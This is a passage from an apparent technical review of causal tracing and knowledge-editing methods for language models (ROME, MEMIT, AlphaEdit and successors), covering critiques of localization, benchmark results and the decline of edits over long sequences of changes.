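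They suggest that restoring neighboring layers together may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them, or that the layers may jointly perform a step that none can perform alone. In either case, the result is evidence about the whole window, but weak evidence about any one layer in it. They advise starting with single layers and using windows only when the single-layer effects are small.

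*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that such interactions affect patching in general. A component's measured effect includes how much its influence depends on the state of the other components. The paper proves that this part grows with the distance between the clean and patched activations, and is negligible when the model behaves almost linearly between them. A strong corruption that moves activations far from their normal values can therefore make a component's score harder to attribute to that component.

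### What restoring and corrupting can prove

Heimersheim and Nanda explain that restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run, as causal tracing does, tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore a behavior, and that copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the original activation was necessary for it.

Suppose an answer depends on two components, A and B. If the model needs both, corrupting either one in a clean run destroys the answer. Restoring only one in a corrupted run does nothing, because the other is still corrupted. If A or B alone is enough, restoring either one recovers the answer, and corrupting either one has no effect. Real models contain both arrangements. Some attention heads act as backups when another head fails, and in one study they made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

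A restored activation contains the results of everything the model computed before it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, even though the head is just as necessary. Similarly, restoring a hidden state at the end of "Space Needle" shows that the rest of the model can get "Seattle" from that state, but not which layer put the information there. ROME's freezing test and Geva and colleagues' attention knockout provide separate evidence about which steps are necessary.

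### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues used their traces to choose which layer to edit, then took the success of middle-layer edits as support for the traces. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this link one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, restoring windows of five MLP layers. They then used ROME to edit each fact at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and at eight other layers between 1 and 28. Many traces peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

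Hase and colleagues found a slight negative correlation (−0.13) between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and the efficacy of editing it there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. If tracing located the best place to edit, facts with a stronger tracing effect at a layer should be easier to change there.

They also measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained, using R², which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The table includes results for other scores, other editing methods and a modified task called fact forcing.

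| Edit and score | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, efficacy | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| ROME, generalization | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.303 |
| ROME, specificity | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| MEMIT, efficacy | 0.677 | 0.024 | 0.678 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, efficacy | 0.756 | 0.062 | 0.758 |
| Fact forcing, fine-tuning five layers, efficacy | 0.634 | 0.100 | 0.666 |

Once the edit layer is known, the trace of a particular fact adds almost nothing to a prediction of how well the edit will work. ROME's own comparison could not have revealed this, because it compared only the average trace and average edit success at each layer. Suppose layer 6 is the best place to edit every fact, and most traces peak there but some peak at layer 18. Both averages then peak at layer 6, but using each fact's trace to choose its edit layer would mean editing some facts at layer 18, where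 edits work less well.

ROME's high success rate limits what the first row of the table can show. Its average efficacy was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, layer 28. Edits failed so rarely at the other layers that tracing had little to predict, and much of the 0.947 probably reflects the drop at layer 28. The other rows largely avoid this problem. Choice of layer explains much less of ROME's generalization, which leaves more for tracing to explain, but tracing adds only 2.4 percentage points, and even less for MEMIT and fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they repeated the analysis on GPT-2 XL, on zsRE, and on the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, where tracing should be most informative. Their evidence is limited to short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters.

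They then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. Switching to erasing or strengthening a fact made little difference, although these tasks might seem to depend more on where the model stores the fact. Tracing helped most in fact forcing, where the edit must make the model give the correct answer even though noise has corrupted the subject, as in causal tracing. Even there it added at most 3.2 points, and always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

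ROME's conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store a fact would explain some of this, since it implies that edits will work at many middle layers regardless of the tracing results. But the edits also worked at layers 1 and 25 of a 28-layer model, which are outside the middle. Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, in which many layers could store a fact, some of them do, and an edit to one layer can override what the others add. They find this surprising because later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones. As evidence of this dependence, they cite a 2021 study by Sumu Zhao and colleagues to show that rearranging layers arbitrarily does great damage to a model, though ROME had relied on the same study for the opposite point.

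Edit success is therefore weak evidence about where a model stores a fact, so ROME's editing results do little to confirm its causal traces. The traces may still be correct. Hase and colleagues accept that causal tracing helped reveal the role of MLP layers at the last subject token, and that ROME works better at that token than at others. In their view, tracing shows where information is present during recall, but not where changing the weights will be most effective.

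Later results from other models are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the rank correlation between traces and edit success across layers is 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, edits worked over a much wider range of layers than the traces suggested. Like ROME's comparison, the LLaDA figure describes the overall pattern across layers, so it does not conflict with the fact-by-fact result in GPT-J.

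The traces can also shift with wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring edits, the trace for the Eiffel Tower peaked at layer 16 with "is in the middle of", at layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". These are only a few examples, but they make it hard to treat the peak as the place where a fact is stored. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) responds to the criticism of localization with an editing method that locates facts more finely, at the level of neurons.

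### False positives and abnormal states

A broader criticism is that interpretability methods can find explanations where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found "significant" responses because it made a great many comparisons without correcting for chance findings. The paper reproduces the problem with a BERT model whose weights are random. Some of the model's activations for 300 film-review sentences correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations also did better than chance.

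That demonstration involves correlations and classifiers, not patching, and a standard statistical correction removes the spurious correlations. For causal methods, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* relies on earlier studies, including one by Méloux and colleagues (2025) that found many incompatible explanations for the same behavior in small networks, even random ones. The paper attributes such cases to overdetermination, where several pathways are each sufficient to produce an output, so an experimenter who finds one can easily mistake it for the mechanism. Backup heads are an example. If many layers can supply the same fact, as Hase and colleagues suggest, that would be another.

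The paper proposes running the same analysis on control networks and reporting a finding only if it stands out from the control results. Twenty random controls are enough to reach the usual 5% significance level. A fully random GPT model would be a poor control for causal tracing because it cannot complete the factual statements. The paper lists milder controls that would suit tracing better, such as a model with one block of layers randomized or a partly trained model.

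Patching can also go wrong by creating states that never occur in normal use. Word replacement avoids this in the corrupted run, because both prompts are ordinary text, but the patched run still mixes activations from two prompts. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate the problem with a model whose normal states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They found that several common interventions on real models also produce unusual states. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but harmful if the unusual state activates a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text and that happens to produce the expected answer.

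Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tried to find out how often the harmful case occurs. They planted hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, that stayed inactive on every test prompt but could respond to abnormal states. This let them check which interventions succeeded for the wrong reason. Methods that use gradient descent to find a direction to patch were especially likely to do so. On a pronoun task, when the planted pathways worked by driving individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of these methods' successes came mainly through the pathways.

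The results for unmodified models were more reassuring. Liu and Chen looked for successful interventions that depended on neurons operating outside their normal range. They found none when they copied a whole activation from one run to another, and at most 0.8% for the other standard interventions. However, in the models with planted pathways, the check detected 80 to 94% of successes that worked through the wrong mechanism when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. The tasks covered grammar, pronouns and indirect objects, but not factual recall.

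## Knowledge editing under toolkits, benchmarks and repeated edits

Doubts about causal tracing did little to slow research on editing, because an edit can succeed even if tracing doesn't explain why. ROME and MEMIT became the starting point for a family of methods called locate-then-edit, which pick out layers thought to hold a fact and rewrite their weights. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) names eleven later methods in this family and calls it a major paradigm for knowledge editing. With so many methods in use, researchers needed common tools and harder tests, and these showed that an edit can pass CounterFact and still fail in ordinary use.

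### A shared toolkit

Early editing methods came with separate code and different input formats, which made them hard to compare. *EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) put ten of them behind a single interface. The user chooses a model and a method and supplies a prompt with its new answer, and the software makes the edit and scores the result. The user can also choose whether each edit starts from the original weights or from those left by the previous edit. The latter, known as sequential editing, has been the hardest test for ROME.

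EasyEdit sorts methods into three families, following a 2023 survey by Yao and colleagues. Memory-based methods keep new facts in the prompt, as IKE does, or in a separate store. GRACE, for example, swaps in stored hidden states when it recognizes an edited prompt. Meta-learning methods, such as MEND, use a learned editor. The locate-then-edit family includes ROME, MEMIT and the knowledge-neuron method. Later papers group the methods differently. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes fine-tuning a fourth group and leaves ROME under locate-then-edit. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) divides methods only by whether they change the model's parameters, which puts ROME in the same group as fine-tuning.

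Besides efficacy, generalization and specificity, EasyEdit reports portability, or whether the model uses the edited fact correctly in related questions. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, a portability question could be which country the Space Needle is in. Wang and colleagues compared methods on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 using zsRE.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Portability |
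|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | 56.94 | 52.02 | 96.32 | 51.03 |
| MEND | 94.24 | 90.27 | 97.04 | 56.95 |
| ROME | 92.45 | 87.04 | 99.63 | 57.47 |
| MEMIT | 92.94 | 85.97 | 99.49 | 60.64 |
| IKE | 100.00 | 99.98 | 69.19 | 67.56 |
| GRACE | 99.22 | 0.43 | 100.00 | 56.87 |

ROME does well on the three older measures, but its portability is 35 points below its efficacy, and even that portability score may be an overestimate. GRACE almost never responds to a paraphrase of the edited prompt but still scores 56.87 on portability, so a model can probably get much of this score without using the edit. IKE has the highest portability in the table, but its specificity is the lowest except for that of knowledge neurons (65.43, not shown), because text placed in the prompt can also affect answers to unrelated questions.

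Toolkits also made it easy to reuse settings. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) note in *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* that once researchers have traced a type of model, later work typically adopts the same layers without tracing again. Lee and colleagues edited layers 4 to 8 in both Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, two families that may not recall facts in the same way. Hase and colleagues found that a fact's trace barely predicts how well an edit to it will work, so skipping the trace probably does little harm in a familiar model, but a default layer range is riskier in a new architecture.

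### What follows from an edit

CounterFact doesn't test the consequences of an edit. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built RippleEdits to test these, using 2,000 recent facts from the Wikidata database and 2,000 invented changes to other facts. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should then:

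- name Prince as a sibling of Carminowe;
- take Carminowe into account when asked the profession of Prince's sibling;
- name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince;
- give the same answer for "Prince Roger Nelson";
- still name Tyka Nelson as a sibling;
- still give the right name for Prince's mother.

Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that worked on the original prompt, and only test questions built on facts the model could recall before the edit. Even so, the editing methods averaged just 38 to 66% across models. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% on logical consequences and about 38% on each kind of two-step question, though its edits rarely failed on aliases.

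ROME's most surprising score is 37.6% on other properties of the same subject, such as Prince's mother, which the edit should not have changed. A likely reason is that ROME computes its key from the subject's name and not from the relation, so any question about Prince retrieves the edited value. CounterFact's specificity test does not detect this damage because its prompts are about different subjects.

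In a sample of 200 failed questions, ROME-edited LLaMA gave the old answer only 20.5% of the time. It declined to answer 45% of the time, with text such as "unknown", and produced something wrong or unrelated in the rest. Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on questions that chain two to four facts. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. Zhong and colleagues kept only chains whose individual facts GPT-J could recall, and counted a chain as correct if the model correctly answered any of three phrasings of the question.

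Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the multi-step questions correctly. This fell to 7.4% after ROME edits and 7.0% after MEMIT edits, although the ROME-edited model could still recall every fact in 84.6% of the chains. Prompting the ROME-edited model to write out its reasoning raised its score to 19.9%. So part of the problem is that the model can recall the new fact but fails to use it when combining facts internally.

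He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, trace this to the layer ROME edits. Earlier work suggested that models resolve the first fact of a chain in early layers and the next one in later layers. To find the country of the world's tallest building, a model must first identify the Burj Khalifa and then look up its location. An early-layer edit to the Burj Khalifa's location may therefore come too soon, because the model hasn't yet identified the building.

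He and colleagues tested this on two-step MQuAKE questions with GPT-J. When they edited layer 5, the model correctly answered 28.3% of questions if the edited fact came first in the chain and 3.9% if it came second. When they edited layer 20, the figures were 3.3% and 10.0%. Edits at layer 20 also generalized poorly to new wordings, which lowered both scores.

Copying the edit into six layers between 5 and 20 raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%, but specificity on CounterFact fell from 76.3 to 17.0 and the generated text became far more repetitive. Edits at many layers can therefore change the model's direct answer, as Hase and colleagues found, but the choice of layer still affects whether the model can reason with the new fact.

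### Natural questions and free-form answers

Yang and colleagues tested whether editing could correct mistakes that models actually make. Their benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions, such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?", from three ordinary question-answering datasets. They edited each model only on questions it had got wrong, then let it answer freely and had another language model judge the answer.

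Earlier tests had usually used teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model each correct token of the answer before it predicts the next. A model that gets the first word of a name wrong can still get credit for the second. Those tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides anything the model adds afterward. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating the name.

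For single edits to Llama 2, ROME's efficacy on QAEdit was 95.5% under the older scoring and 58.5% under the new one. Yang and colleagues obtained these scores with R-ROME, a variant that corrects an inconsistency in how the original code handles keys. Under the new scoring, ROME still did better than several newer methods, including the memory-based GRACE (1.2%) and WISE (21.6%), but slightly worse than a form of fine-tuning (61.1%).

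Most of the drop comes from the scoring, since results on zsRE and CounterFact fell as well. In a controlled test on Llama 3, the judge accepted 95.4% of ROME's answers when Yang and colleagues cut them to the correct length, but only 47.8% when the model decided where to stop. Adding task instructions to the prompt helped the model stop, but accuracy was still only 55.6%. High efficacy scores in older papers are therefore good evidence that the edited model starts with the right answer, but much weaker evidence that the whole answer is usable.

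### Gradual and sudden forgetting

The MEMIT experiments had already shown ROME degrading over repeated edits. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) tracked this decline edit by edit in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*. They applied up to 1,000 sequential CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using four random samples so the result wouldn't depend on one particular order. No subject appeared twice in a sample, so no edit should have overwritten another.

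At first, nearly every new ROME edit worked, but specificity declined steadily, the model gradually lost earlier edits, and its scores on general language tasks fell. Then, between about 100 and 1,000 edits, the model abruptly lost almost all the earlier edits and could no longer perform the language tasks or take new edits reliably. Gupta and colleagues traced this collapse to single "disabling edits", which moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far from their original values as normal edits did.

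R-ROME is meant to prevent such collapses, but it doesn't make long sequences of edits safe. In Yang and colleagues' test on Llama 2, R-ROME's efficacy was 0.1% after 1,000 sequential edits. MEMIT, also applied one edit at a time, scored 0.2%.

Yang and colleagues also varied MEMIT's batch size. MEMIT did best when it inserted all the facts at once, and its performance fell sharply as the batches got smaller, which helps explain its large advantage over ROME in the original 10,000-edit comparison. The update formula takes all the new keys in a batch into account together, but when updates are made in sequence, each can disturb the ones before it. Even MEMIT's best result on 1,000 facts was below 30% under free-form scoring.

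Lee and colleagues saw a similar effect across languages. They used MEMIT to compute updates for 700 facts separately in 12 languages, then added the updates together. Average accuracy in Llama 3.1 was zero in every language. When they also used the keys from the other languages to compute each update, accuracy in English was 66%.

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, propose an explanation for how an edit can harm seemingly unrelated facts. They trained a small transformer on 2,048 made-up entities arranged in rings, with relations such as "two places clockwise", and found that the model's hidden states also formed rings. A ROME edit that changed one entity's neighbor also distorted the positions of other entities, and the distortion grew with the distance between the old and new neighbors. The researchers found similar effects for days of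 the week in Llama and Mamba models, although the most detailed evidence comes from the small model.

### Protecting existing keys

ROME and MEMIT penalize changes to a layer's output for existing keys, but they don't prevent them. AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues published in 2025, allows the update to use only directions that the protected keys don't use. It starts with a matrix K₀ whose columns are keys sampled from knowledge to preserve. The eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues of effectively zero give the unused directions. If these eigenvectors form the columns of U₀, the projection matrix is:

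P = U₀U₀ᵀ

Multiplying a protected key by P gives zero, so an update of the form ΔP leaves the layer's output for that key unchanged, however large Δ is. AlphaEdit chooses Δ to fit the new facts while penalizing large changes and disruption to earlier edits. For a single first edit with no size penalty, the solution is ROME's update rule with P in place of C⁻¹.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, ROME's edit mapped (1, 0) to (0, 1) but also changed the output for the overlapping key (0.6, 0.8). To protect that key, AlphaEdit can use only the direction at right angles to it, (0.8, −0.6), so the projection P has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). The edited matrix has rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). It maps (1, 0) to (0, 1) and still maps (0.6, 0.8) to itself. However, it maps (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25), whereas ROME's edit left the output for that key unchanged.

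The protection covers only the sampled keys and others that lie in the same directions. The less of the new key that lies outside the protected directions, the larger the weight change the edit needs, and if none of it does, the edit is impossible. A real layer has thousands of dimensions rather than two, so it has more independent directions available for edits, but still a limited number.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated and extended the original experiments. After 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, efficacy was above 99% in Llama 3, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, within half a percentage point of the figures Fang and colleagues reported. Specificity in Llama 3 fell from 89.5 to 69.0, also close to the original result.

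Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce the reported text quality. The edited models produced incoherent text, which the efficacy score doesn't measure because it only compares the probabilities of two answers. A likely bug in the text-generation code caused part of the problem. Replacing that code seemed to fix the output of unedited models but not of edited ones, so they couldn't tell how much of the damage came from the edits.

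AlphaEdit also worked on Qwen2.5, with an efficacy of 99.8%, but not on Gemma-2 (45.3%) or Phi-3 (48.9%). Gemma-2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the hidden state, which may break the assumption that the effect of a weight change reaches the hidden state unaltered. The Phi-3 result is harder to interpret because even the unedited model gave "Paris" and "Berlin" nearly equal probability where only one was right, which suggests a problem with the test setup.

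After 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48 and 49% in all four models tested, about what choosing randomly between the old and new answers would give. By 10,000 edits it had returned to 97.8% in GPT-J and 69.4% in Llama 3, but Suresh and Hariharan could not say whether the recovery was genuine. Llama 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 over the 10,000 edits.

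Chen and colleagues try to reduce interference between edits through the values instead of the keys. They show that the overlap between two weight updates is the product of the similarity between the edits' changes to the layer's output and the similarity between their rescaled keys. Their method, built on MEMIT, therefore pushes most entries of each output change toward zero, so that different edits are less likely to alter the same entries and their updates overlap less. An edit can still shift the output for another fact if the two keys overlap.

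### ROME and MEMIT in 2026

Jung and colleagues recently compared existing methods with their own, LightEdit, over 1,000 sequential edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. LightEdit does not change the model's weights. It retrieves relevant facts from an external store, adds them to the prompt and lowers the probability of the old answer's first token. These are the results on CounterFact.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
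|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.8 | 0.5 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 71.4 | 64.1 | 53.3 |
| LightEdit | 99.7 | 81.4 | 97.8 |

On zsRE, ROME's efficacy was 4.2%, below the unedited model's 28.5%. ROME's edits also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general abilities, from 68.1 to 26.9, and MEMIT's lowered it to 23.5. AlphaEdit brought the MMLU score down to 36.6 after 1,000 edits, whereas Suresh and Hariharan saw steady decline in Llama 3 only after about 5,000. They edited in batches of 100, which may explain some of the difference.

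Fine-tuning, the weak baseline in ROME's original comparison, has since become a serious rival. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) argue in *KLOD* that its main fault is the training objective. Standard fine-tuning keeps raising the new answer's probability even when it is already high, and doesn't limit changes in the probabilities of other words. KLOD stops raising the new answer's probability at a set threshold, 85% in the main experiments, and penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of the other words.

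After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, KLOD had an efficacy of 99.7% and a specificity of 44.8%. AlphaEdit scored 80.3% and 15.8% respectively, and ROME scored 15.4% and 1.0%. AlphaEdit generalized better than KLOD, at 59.4% to 47.4%. The test setup favors KLOD because it trains on all 3,000 facts together over several passes, while ROME has to insert them one by one. KLOD changes the same kind of MLP matrix as ROME, but in Llama 3 it edits layer 22, far above the layers 4 to 8 that Lee and colleagues took from earlier locate-then-edit work.
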